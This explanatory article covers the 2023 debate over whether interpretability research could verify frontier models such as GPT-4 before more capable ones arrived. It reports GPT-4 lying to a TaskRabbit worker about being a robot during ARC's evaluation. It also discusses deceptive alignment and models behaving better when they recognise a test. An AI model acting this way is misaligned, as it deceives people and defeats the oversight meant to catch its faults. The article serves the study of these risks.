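# The 2023 dispute over whether interpretability could verify frontier model safety in time

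## What it would take to verify a model like GPT-4 from the inside

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. An automatic training process adjusts those numbers over vast quantities of text until the predictions are good, so nobody designs how the finished program works. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal numbers. In 2023, AI safety researchers disagreed over whether interpretability could ever show that one of the largest models was safe, and whether it could do so before much stronger models arrived. The largest models that year included GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14.

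### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives many such results but few details about the system. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It first learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from public and licensed text, and OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer. OpenAI left out the model's size, the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the computing power used, the make-up of the training data and the details of the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. It promised further details to selected third parties.

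Researchers outside OpenAI had to guess at GPT-4's basic details. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) includes an attempt to estimate the model's size from a single chart in OpenAI's report. More than a year later, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the GPT-4 entry in an index of developers' openness, still showed a score of zero for disclosure of data size. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, arranged in 48 layers, that are open to anyone, as *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) notes. Outside researchers could therefore study GPT-2's internals, but they could only send GPT-4 text and read its output.

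OpenAI's safety evidence was also of that second kind, because it came from behavioural evaluation, which means testing a model by its outputs alone. From August 2022 OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk, to provoke early versions of GPT-4 into harmful answers. Its staff also built automated tests with prompts meant to elicit content such as hate speech or advice on self-harm, and used classifiers and human reviewers to identify the bad answers. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to go along with requests for disallowed content. On a public set of prompts that tend to elicit abuse, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", inputs crafted to get around a model's training, still worked, and it called the expert testing "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible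 risks".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources on its own. ARC's preliminary evidence suggested that it could not. But ARC tested earlier versions of the model, not the one OpenAI released, and could not fine-tune them, or train them further, on these tasks. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would require testing that version and fine-tuning it. During ARC's tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, so the testers could read that, before lying, it had reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

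That written step makes the episode look like deception rather than error. Without it, the testers would have had a false sentence and no way to tell how the model had arrived at it. Written reasoning is still weak evidence. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), a survey from April of that year, the reasoning that models write out does not reliably correspond to the process that produces their answers, and no technique then available could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals lay behind an output. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same month that "we don't understand how it works" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The gap has since narrowed but not closed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) still describes the existing methods as partially explaining processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

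### Why passing tests does not verify a model

Verification here means showing that a model will not behave dangerously even on inputs nobody has tested. A test result only estimates the model's average behaviour on inputs like those in the test. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 randomly drawn tests in an evaluation. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 0.03%. A perfect score is therefore compatible with three failures in every 10,000 conversations, or 300 a day at a million conversations a day. A developer might accept that rate for toxic language, but even one failure is too many if the action does irreversible harm.

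This arithmetic also favours the tests, because it assumes that users will send the same sort of input as the testers did. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023, Beth Barnes, who led the ARC team, gave two reasons for doubting a model that behaves well in tests. Testers can try very few prompts compared with the public, so some untested case may always remain. A capable model might also recognise a test and give the answers that lead to reward or release. The worst version of this is usually called deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under oversight because that serves aims it would pursue differently without oversight. More tests of the same kind don't help against it, since the model would pass those as well. Barnes was not accusing GPT-4 of this. Her team mostly tested what the model could do, and she planned to work more on its inclinations later.

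The second worry was largely hypothetical in 2023, but a later experiment by Anthropic, another AI company, gives it some support. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of the experiment, in which researchers found a direction in a Claude model's internal numbers that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. When they suppressed it, misaligned behaviour in their audits rose moderately, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. Changing the model's internals therefore showed that the ordinary audit had probably made the model look somewhat better than it was.

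In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal essay of May 24, 2023, Anthropic interpretability researcher Chris Olah wanted to be able to claim that "a model will never lie", or that it will never manipulate people (Olah, 2023). A claim like this would be enough, but it must hold for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. It therefore concerns the worst case, whereas machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution. Olah suggested that the claim might only need to rule out deliberate failures, not honest mistakes, but he found it very unclear how to capture "deliberate" in a formal statement.

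A sample of a model's outputs, however large, cannot establish a claim about every input. If anything can, it is a fact about the mechanism that produces the outputs.

### Neurons, features and superposition

The mechanism consists of two kinds of number, parameters and activations. Parameters are fixed by training, determine what the network computes, and stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. In his June 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Anyone who has the model can inspect both, but neither comes with labels explaining what the numbers represent.

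A network arranges its computation in layers, and a neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation for each piece of text processed. Interpretation would be simplest if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some do, particularly in image classifiers, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or dog heads. A property of the input that a network represents internally is called a feature. Most neurons in language models are harder to interpret, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

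The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. For example, a simplified neuron whose activation can be positive or negative could represent two features, "this text is in French" and "this text is about chess". French adds 1 to the activation and chess subtracts 1, and later parts of the network treat a positive activation as French and a negative one as chess.

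| The text is | Activation | Network reads French | Network reads chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither French nor about chess | 0 | no | no |
| French only | 1 | yes | no |
| about chess only | −1 | no | yes |
| French and about chess | 0 | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |

Sharing a neuron between two features reduces mistakes when the features are rare. Suppose French and chess each appear in one text in a hundred, independently of each other. Over 10,000 texts, a neuron reserved for French would miss about 100 chess texts. A neuron shared by the two features would make about two mistakes, both on the one text that is in French and about chess. If each feature appeared in half of all texts, either neuron would make about 5,000 mistakes, so sharing would have no advantage.

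Small networks, at least, learn superposition through training without being designed to use it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained miniature networks on artificial data whose features were known in advance. In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As they became rarer, it began to pack in extra features, starting with the less important, with some interference as a result. In another experiment, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled just one feature when the features were common, but once they were rare enough, neurons handled mixtures and the network still computed a useful approximation. So a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

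Real models have far more room for this. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Researchers therefore usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which is a pattern across many neurons or, as a special case, a single neuron. Language also has many rare features. Elhage and colleagues gave themselves as an example, since language models have information about some of them even though their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

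How much of this carries over to a model like GPT-4 was uncertain and still is. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models. Neurons can also respond to unrelated things without crowding, because a network may have room for all its features and still represent them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Each neuron then responds partly to several features. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has yet measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Under either explanation, someone inspecting a model can't assume that each neuron represents one feature.

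A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In an image network, for instance, features for a snout, fur and eyes may feed into a feature for a dog's head. Olah used this example to explain why he studied the small parts first and built up to the whole, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Top-down interpretability instead starts from a concept of interest, such as honesty, and looks for where the network represents it. Suppose a researcher looks for "dog head" in a layer that has so far computed only snouts, fur and eyes. Those three features together predict a dog's head very well, so the researcher will wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head detector. A search for "deception" could go wrong in the same way, and researchers would be less likely to notice.

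### The plan to list every feature

Olah started from the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different inputs of just 100 tokens, too many to check a model's behaviour on each. Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish. Olah had once put a good deal of hope in considering only realistic text, but gave that up because realistic inputs can also vary in too many independent ways.

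Looking inside the model doesn't remove the difficulty by itself, because the space of possible activations also grows exponentially. A thousand neurons that could each be only on or off would have about 10^301 joint states. Programmers handle the same problem in an unfamiliar program without going through every state the computer's memory could be in. They divide the memory into variables, work out what each one means, and read the instructions that connect them. If activations likewise divide into features that people can understand one at a time, then a thousand neurons holding, say, 5,000 features would need 5,000 explanations and an account of how the features connect. That would be a lot of work, but not an impossible amount.

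*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* is much more pessimistic about the same numbers. It argues that with hundreds of billions of connections, any precise explanation of a model's behaviour is bound to be too complex for a human to understand. Olah's note had already offered a partial answer. A compiled operating system is also enormous, and people have often come to understand such things eventually. But the comparison assumes that networks have something like variables, and unlike a network, an operating system is written by people in parts that make sense to them.

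In the closing part of their September 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues described how understanding a model could help show that it is safe. They wanted confidence that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and they thought a complete list of its features would be a promising tool. This plan is called enumerative safety. With such a list, researchers could make statements about "all features" or "no feature", which come much closer to a claim about all behaviour than any set of test results does. The list would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for, because it would include every feature, whether or not anyone had looked for it.

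In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues said they hoped the final check would show that features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain specified circuits, rather than that the model has no such features. A model that represents the world has to represent the unpleasant things in it, and one that can summarise a novel about a swindler presumably has features for swindling. Those features could feed the circuits that describe characters in a story, but would have to stay out of whatever circuits determine what the model tells its user. The plan therefore needs the circuits as well as the list of features, and someone has to say which circuits are the dangerous ones.

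Superposition makes the first step, listing a model's features, difficult. If a network had no superposition and each feature lined up with its own neuron, listing the neurons would amount to listing the features. Elhage and colleagues discussed three approaches to the problem. Developers could train models without superposition, which was easy in toy models but would probably make a large model perform much worse. Researchers could instead work out after training which directions in a model's activations are features, the approach that later led to sparse autoencoders. They could also combine the two. Elhage and colleagues thought all three looked very difficult for a modern language model. They found some encouragement in their toy models, where superposition disappeared entirely under some conditions, which suggested that eliminating it might at least be possible. They also ruled out explaining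 the model only for a narrow range of inputs, since a safety claim needs an explanation that holds across the full range and beyond it.

A "complete" list of a model's features is also hard to define, because there is no settled definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat or car" is as much a feature as "cat", and the list is endless. If only properties that humans understand count, the list is shorter but omits whatever the model represents that people have no concept for, which a safety check can hardly ignore. Elhage and colleagues used a third definition, in which a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote its own neuron. This avoids both problems, but it defines a model's features by reference to a larger model that may not exist, which makes it hard to know when the list is finished.

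By May 2023 Olah was writing about models with millions of neurons and, because of superposition, probably many more features. He didn't expect anyone to read a full list of those features. But he argued that features often come in families. For example, some language models seem to have neurons for particular words in particular languages, and these form a grid that a reader can understand as one pattern with two variables. If most features fall into such families, a very long list could still be manageable, much as a large database is. He also hoped that findings would transfer from one model to the next, and accepted, with reservations, that AI might have to do some of the explaining.

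Olah suggested that a complete set of features "might" give researchers something to enumerate over, and so a way to cover all of a model's behaviour "in some sense". He called this a "vague, highly speculative idea" and described the whole research direction as a north star with a significant chance of not working. Nobody at Anthropic claimed in 2023 that they could verify GPT-4 or were close to doing so.

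The dispute over whether listing a model's features and circuits was the right goal combined two separate questions. The first was whether researchers could finish the list in time for the models that companies were actually releasing, before larger ones replaced them. The second was whether a finished list would prove a model safe. A person can believe that AI will soon do the listing at any scale and still think, as critics argued in August 2023, that "this model will never deliberately deceive anyone" does not follow from "these features stay out of those circuits". A person can also accept that inference but expect the list to arrive years too late. GPT-4 presented a more basic obstacle, because making the list requires the model's parameters and OpenAI had not published them.

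## The argument that understanding could not keep pace with capability

Whether researchers could fully understand a frontier model in time depended on how fast interpretability research and AI development moved. By mid-2023 researchers had explained only a handful of language-model behaviours in detail, most of them simple and most in small models. Three studies show how much work such explanations took and how much they left out.

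### What researchers had explained by mid-2023

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how, focusing on the model's 144 attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. The heads do something similar to listing the names, crossing out any name that occurs twice and answering with the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others use that signal to steer a last group away from "John", and the last group copies "Mary" to the output.

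To find these heads, the team ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's output with the output it gives when the same sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the head mattered. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 heads in seven groups. When they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, 87% of the preference remained.

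The explanation was less complete than that figure suggests. When the team disabled the main heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead. In the hardest test, they removed some of the 26 heads from both the circuit and the full model and searched for removals that made the two behave differently. The worst gap they found was 87% of the original preference, so the full model contains relevant components that the circuit lacks. They also didn't explain the layers of neurons between the attention layers, which the model needs for the task. The analysis covers only one kind of sentence, which the team generated from 15 templates.

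Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had similar trouble with a far smaller model, with two layers of eight attention heads each. They studied induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Dursley" and the model has just read "Durs" again, an induction head makes "ley" more likely. On the standard account, this takes two steps. A head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, so "ley" is marked with "Durs". When "Durs" comes up again, a head in the second layer finds the token with that mark and copies it.

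The team tested this account with *causal scrubbing*. The tester keeps the information that an explanation treats as relevant, replaces everything else with activations from an unrelated text, and measures how well the model still predicts. When the induction heads received only unrelated text, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose from 0.160 to 0.213 on a set of tokens where induction tends to help. An explanation that left out nothing important should recover the full 0.053. The table gives the share each version recovered, according to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*.

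| Explanation | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard two-step account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also lets the heads match on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leaves several first-layer heads as they are | 91% |
| Treats some of those heads as always reading the current token | 86% |

The last version scores lower than the one before it but explains more, because leaving a head as it is preserves its contribution without explaining how it works. The team considered even the last version neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a human. They had also asked some of the researchers behind the standard two-step account to guess how much it would recover, and the guesses were roughly right. So specialists already knew that the account was a simplification, even for a model with 16 heads.

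*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) applied the same kind of tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which answer is right and then give its letter. The team studied how Chinchilla gets from the answer to the letter. They could not have studied this in smaller versions of the model, which can't do it. When answering by letter, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, while the full model scored 68%.

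The methods for locating the relevant parts worked on a model of this size. The team found that 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 layers of neurons accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When they copied the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

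The team had less success working out what the components represent. The most interesting heads pick out the letter of the correct answer, and the team could compress the information these heads use to do this into three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If the dimensions encoded only position, changing the labels wouldn't matter. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The team also couldn't satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effect had a much smaller effect overall. Lieberum and colleagues called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and asked for more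 automation because the manual work was so laborious.

Existing tools could still find where a simple computation happens in a model with many parameters, which was progress in the eight months since the GPT-2 study. But the team had traced only the last steps of naming a letter, and they left how Chinchilla determines the right answer to future work. They also relied on DeepMind's internal access to the model, and no outside group had such access to GPT-4.

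### From slow progress to a losing race

At the end of March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for two decades, called in *Time* magazine for a halt to large training runs. In an interview the next day, he described AI as "storming ahead a bit faster" than anyone's ability to ensure a good outcome. He said alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would not be solved in a few years. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous, but it had gone further than he had expected from this kind of model, and he no longer trusted himself to predict what a model two generations later could do.

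Two other writers supplied much of the supporting detail: Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Put together, their claims make an argument like this:

1. Showing that a powerful model is safe requires an understanding of how it works, because tests of its outputs are not enough.
2. Researchers have explained only simple behaviours, and each explanation has taken a great deal of expert labour.
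3. Developers can make models more capable without understanding them, and they are doing so quickly.
4. Better understanding will also make models more capable, probably before it makes them safer.
5. Therefore models will become dangerous before anyone understands them well enough to show that they are safe.

The conclusion also assumes that explaining stays slow. If AI could do the explaining, as OpenAI began to try in May 2023, the second premise could stop being true without any change in the others. The third premise was the least disputed, and GPT-4 was a good example of it.

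Casper had argued for the second premise in detail in February 2023, in a series of twelve blog posts called the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence". He worked on interpretability himself and considered the research valuable, but he complained that mechanistic interpretability, despite its central place in AI safety, had produced almost nothing that an engineer would choose to use.

Casper blamed this partly on the choice of tasks. The hard part of explaining a network is coming up with the right hypothesis about its mechanism, and researchers kept picking tasks where the hypothesis was obvious, such as finding the name that occurs only once. But people use neural networks for problems that nobody can write a program for, and Casper expected the dangerous failures of advanced systems to come from mechanisms that are just as hard to work out. If so, success on easy tasks is weak evidence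 that the same methods will explain those mechanisms.

He also accused the field of cherry-picking. A large network contains so many neurons and connections that some will look meaningful by chance, and papers tended to show the clearest examples. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers can get a network to perform a task just by deleting the parameters that don't help. Some popular tools also did worse than simpler ones. One generates artificial images that strongly activate a neuron, but when Borowski and colleagues tested it in 2020, people predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary example images.

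Casper credited Wang and colleagues with careful tests and with coming closest to a practical use. They had reasoned that if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence in which Mary appears again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They had correctly predicted the model's behaviour from its internal workings, which is the kind of thing a safety check would need to do. But they admitted that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand why the sentences worked.

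Several readers objected that science often proceeds by solving toy problems first. Wang and colleagues had made a similar point when they compared their narrow example with the model organisms that biologists study to learn about other species. The comparison has held up in one sense, since researchers still use the same task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026) returns to GPT-2 small and the sentences about two people because the answers are easy to score and earlier circuit work is available for comparison. The task is a good test bed for these reasons, but success on it doesn't show whether the same methods work on the problems Casper had in mind.

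The Chinchilla study appeared five months after Casper's posts and answered his criticism that the methods would not scale to large models. It did little to answer his criticism about easy tasks, because the team chose to study multiple-choice letters partly because the task was algorithmic. Casper wanted benchmarks to settle such questions. In a May interview (Filan, 2023), he discussed one he had helped develop, which hides "Trojan horses" inside networks and measures whether interpretability tools can find them. He stayed in the field and co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose methods he had criticised.

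### Whether understanding helps capability first

Soares gave his fullest argument for the fourth premise in his October 25, 2023 essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expected a close look inside a large language model to reveal a mess of coincidences and hacks. He argued that anyone who untangles that mess well enough to aim the model can also remove its inefficiencies, which makes it more capable. Soares guessed that the big capability gains would come first, because inefficiencies are easier to notice than wrong aims, and that alignment would then "always be in catch-up mode".

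If Soares was right, putting more people on interpretability would speed up capability as well as understanding, and capability would benefit sooner. He therefore had little faith in a pause meant to give alignment research more time. He thought humanity should stop entirely and look for another route, such as uploading human minds. He still called interpretability an important foundation for a future science of artificial minds.

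Soares predicted the order of discoveries but gave no example of it happening with interpretability. His prediction is also in tension with Casper's complaint. If mechanistic interpretability had given engineers few new architectures, debugging techniques or other tools by early 2023, it can't have done much for capabilities either. Soares and Casper could both still be right, because the useful insights might come only when the understanding is much deeper. If so, we can infer little from the 2023 evidence about which kind of insight will come first.

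One reader of the essay also questioned whether the two kinds of progress need the same knowledge. Making a network more efficient requires a detailed understanding of its algorithms, but confidence that it will behave well in new situations might only require knowing some of its broad properties and how training produces them. If so, Soares's worry applies mainly to the bottom-up research that Olah and others were doing, and much less to methods that look for a single property such as honesty. Soares would presumably reply that nobody can trust the broad properties without knowing the underlying algorithms, but neither he nor the reader had a worked example.

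### "We know nothing" and "we know too little"

In public, Yudkowsky sometimes put the second premise much more strongly, saying that nobody has any idea what goes on inside these models. Some readers on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this dispute took place, replied that this was false. Researchers had found circuits, and they had changed a model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These readers argued that one could honestly call such progress insufficient, but could not deny that it existed.

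Yudkowsky's defenders argued that if people understood how a large model works, someone should be able to write the same algorithms by hand, but nobody could. The critics thought this standard was too strict, because a person can know a great deal about a video game, and even edit its saved files, without being able to program it. Soares later clarified, in a colleague's paraphrase, that he was not claiming zero understanding, only that nobody had predicted the specific abilities or weaknesses of new models, or had learned enough from one to build better algorithms by hand.

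The critics were right about the wording, and the difference matters for the argument about pace. Pessimism would need little further support if researchers knew nothing after years of work, but if they know a little and are learning more, the pessimist has to say how fast that knowledge is growing and how much of it a safety claim requires. In 2023 nobody had a good answer to either question. But the critics' examples fell far short of the knowledge needed for verification. Changing where a model places the Eiffel Tower shows some control over one fact, but it doesn't explain how the model uses that fact to give directions to the tower.

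Yudkowsky and others often called language models "giant inscrutable matrices", after the huge tables of numbers that make them up. The phrase suggests that AI built some other way would be easier to read. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay from April 2023, argues that this is probably backwards. Every known generally intelligent system, including every animal brain, consists of a vast number of simple connected units, and the matrices are the easiest of these systems to study. Their operations happen in a fixed order, and anyone with the file can copy it and read every number exactly. In a brain, the units fire at different times, and just measuring the strength of the connections would be an enormous job.

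The essay also attributes the difficulty to the subject matter. A model that predicts all of human writing as well as GPT-4 does must represent a great deal about the world, so any system with the same ability would be hard to understand at first, whatever it was made of. I find this argument more convincing than the claim about brains, which rests on the failure of other approaches so far. Those failures may only show that nobody has found the right approach.

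None of this slows down AI development, as the essay admits. It does undermine the advice to switch to a different technology. If there is no more readable alternative, people who expect powerful AI soon and doubt that interpretability will be ready have one fewer option. The essay's comparison with astronomy is more hopeful, because the tables of planetary positions also looked impossible to understand around 1600, and Kepler found his laws in them.

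### Yudkowsky's prediction market

Yudkowsky also expressed his pessimism as a question people could bet on. *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern...?* is a market on Manifold, where users trade play money and the price serves as a probability. It resolves to yes if anyone finds, inside a large language model, a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006, before the rise of deep learning. Yudkowsky decides whether a discovery counts.

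His criteria rule out the location of the Eiffel Tower, because programmers could already represent such a fact in 2006. They also rule out a map with spatial coordinates, a standard statistical method such as linear regression, and a learning algorithm that neuroscientists already knew. The three studies from 2022 and 2023 would almost certainly have failed too, since crossing out repeated names, continuing a repeated pattern and finding an item in a list are all familiar operations.

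The cut-off is 2006 because the methods of that time could not hold a realistic conversation or invent a funny new joke, whereas language models can do much more. Yudkowsky argues that if researchers find only patterns that people knew in 2006, they have not yet found what accounts for the difference. But the difference might come from millions of familiar patterns working together, in which case researchers could understand a model completely and the answer would still be no. Conversely, a single unfamiliar pattern would be enough for a yes, even if researchers did not understand the rest of the model.

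In a May 2026 copy of the page, traders put the chance of a yes at 26%, which suggests they doubted Yudkowsky would accept any discovery by the December 31, 2026 deadline. This is weak evidence about the overall pace of interpretability, because the question concerns how novel a discovery is, not how much of a model researchers can explain.

### Amodei's target and the speed of AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the situation much as the sceptics had. He wrote of "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and said that AI was ahead. But he was far more hopeful than Yudkowsky about how the race could end. Recent results had convinced him that the field was on the verge of a breakthrough, and he said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability could reliably diagnose problems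 in even very advanced AI, much as an MRI scan does in a patient.

He worried that powerful AI would arrive before interpretability was ready. In April 2025 he was confident that interpretability would succeed within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, the gap is at least three years, although interpretability could succeed sooner than he estimated. He proposed to narrow the gap with more researchers and with export controls on chips, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years to spend on interpretability, though that lead alone would not close a three-year gap.

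Anthropic also set itself a nearer goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is much less than the claim Olah had hoped for in 2023, that a model will never lie, because a check that detects most problems can still miss a serious one. Amodei argued that partial progress would still help, since every advance makes faults easier to find. In one Anthropic exercise, several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that colleagues had deliberately put into a model. He also acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while even a small one might contain a billion or more, and its researchers had traced only a few of the millions of circuits he expected to exist.

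Model capabilities have since grown quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, the horizon was about an hour on tasks that mostly involve software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, 2026, METR reports that the horizon on such tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

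Interpretability has no comparable measure, so nobody can calculate how far behind it is or whether the gap is growing. Counting features or circuits doesn't solve this, because the total is unknown and a larger count need not make a model's behaviour easier to predict. Anthropic's target date can, however, be compared with METR's trend. Strictly, "by 2027" means before the year begins, which leaves less than a month from early December 2026. If it means the end of 2027, and time horizons keep doubling at the same rate until then, they will grow more than tenfold again. Anthropic's researchers would then have to diagnose models far more capable than the ones on which they are now developing their methods.

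## Using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2

If AI models took over explaining neural networks, improvements in AI would also speed up interpretability, and the two might advance at the same rate. On May 9, 2023, eight weeks after GPT-4's release, ten OpenAI researchers published a large-scale attempt to automate this work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). They used GPT-4 to write and score a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

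OpenAI presented the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research. Inspecting neurons by hand doesn't work well for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. OpenAI said its approach "scales with the pace of AI development" because more capable models should write better explanations.

### From sample text to a score

The method has three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in notes for a class:

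1. **Explain.** The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and pick out the 20 that activate a given neuron most strongly. GPT-4 receives such examples, with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

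Suppose that a neuron responds to "bread" and "cake" but to no other food, and that GPT-4 describes it as responding to "words for baked goods". The simulation might look like this, if each word counts as one token:

| | She | sold | bread | and | cake | but | no | scones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

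Subtracting each row's average (1.75 and 3.75) from its entries, multiplying the two rows together word by word and adding up the products gives 87.5. Dividing that by the square root of the two rows' sums of squares multiplied together, √(75.5 × 187.5), or about 119, gives the correlation, which is the score: 0.74. Predicting 10 for "bread" instead of 8 lowers the score only a little, because correlation ignores scale, but the false positive on "scones" lowers it a lot. If the sentence had ended in "tea", both rows would have ended in 0 and the score would have been 0.99, even though the description would have been just as wrong.

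Most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any of the words a neuron responds to. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random text.

The team also had a more demanding test. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measures how far the model's word predictions shift, compared with the shift when the neuron is fixed at its average. This shows whether the explanation captures what matters to the rest of the network. Because the test takes a lot of compute, the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, since GPT-4 might have been scoring well with wording that only another copy of GPT-4 could use.

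### Most explanations scored poorly

GPT-4 produced an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 explanations, or more than 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 explained many interesting neurons poorly. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's.

The results were discouraging for the hope of keeping pace with larger models. Scores rose slowly when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but Atkinson and Feucht wrote that they "plummet" as the model being explained gets larger. OpenAI suspected that later layers were harder to explain. If a developer used its newest model to explain another of the same size, both models would grow with each generation, and on the 2023 trends the explanations would get worse unless someone improved the method.

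Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after coming up with possible counterexamples, and when the team trained the explained model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The largest gain came from explaining directions in the space of activations instead of single neurons, which superposition makes hard to describe. In layer 10, where the average neuron scored 0.147, the team searched for directions that would be easy to explain, and these averaged 0.718, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. However, the search adjusts each direction until it fits its explanation, so a high score is partly a result of the search itself. It doesn't establish that GPT-2 XL uses those directions, or that enough of them exist to account for everything the layer does.

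OpenAI acknowledged further limits. A short sentence may not be able to describe a neuron that is complicated or that represents a concept people have no word for. The method also relates a neuron only to the input text and ignores its effect on the output. For example, one neuron that activates on full stops might cause later layers to begin the next word with a capital letter, while another might be used to count sentences, but the method would give both the same explanation.

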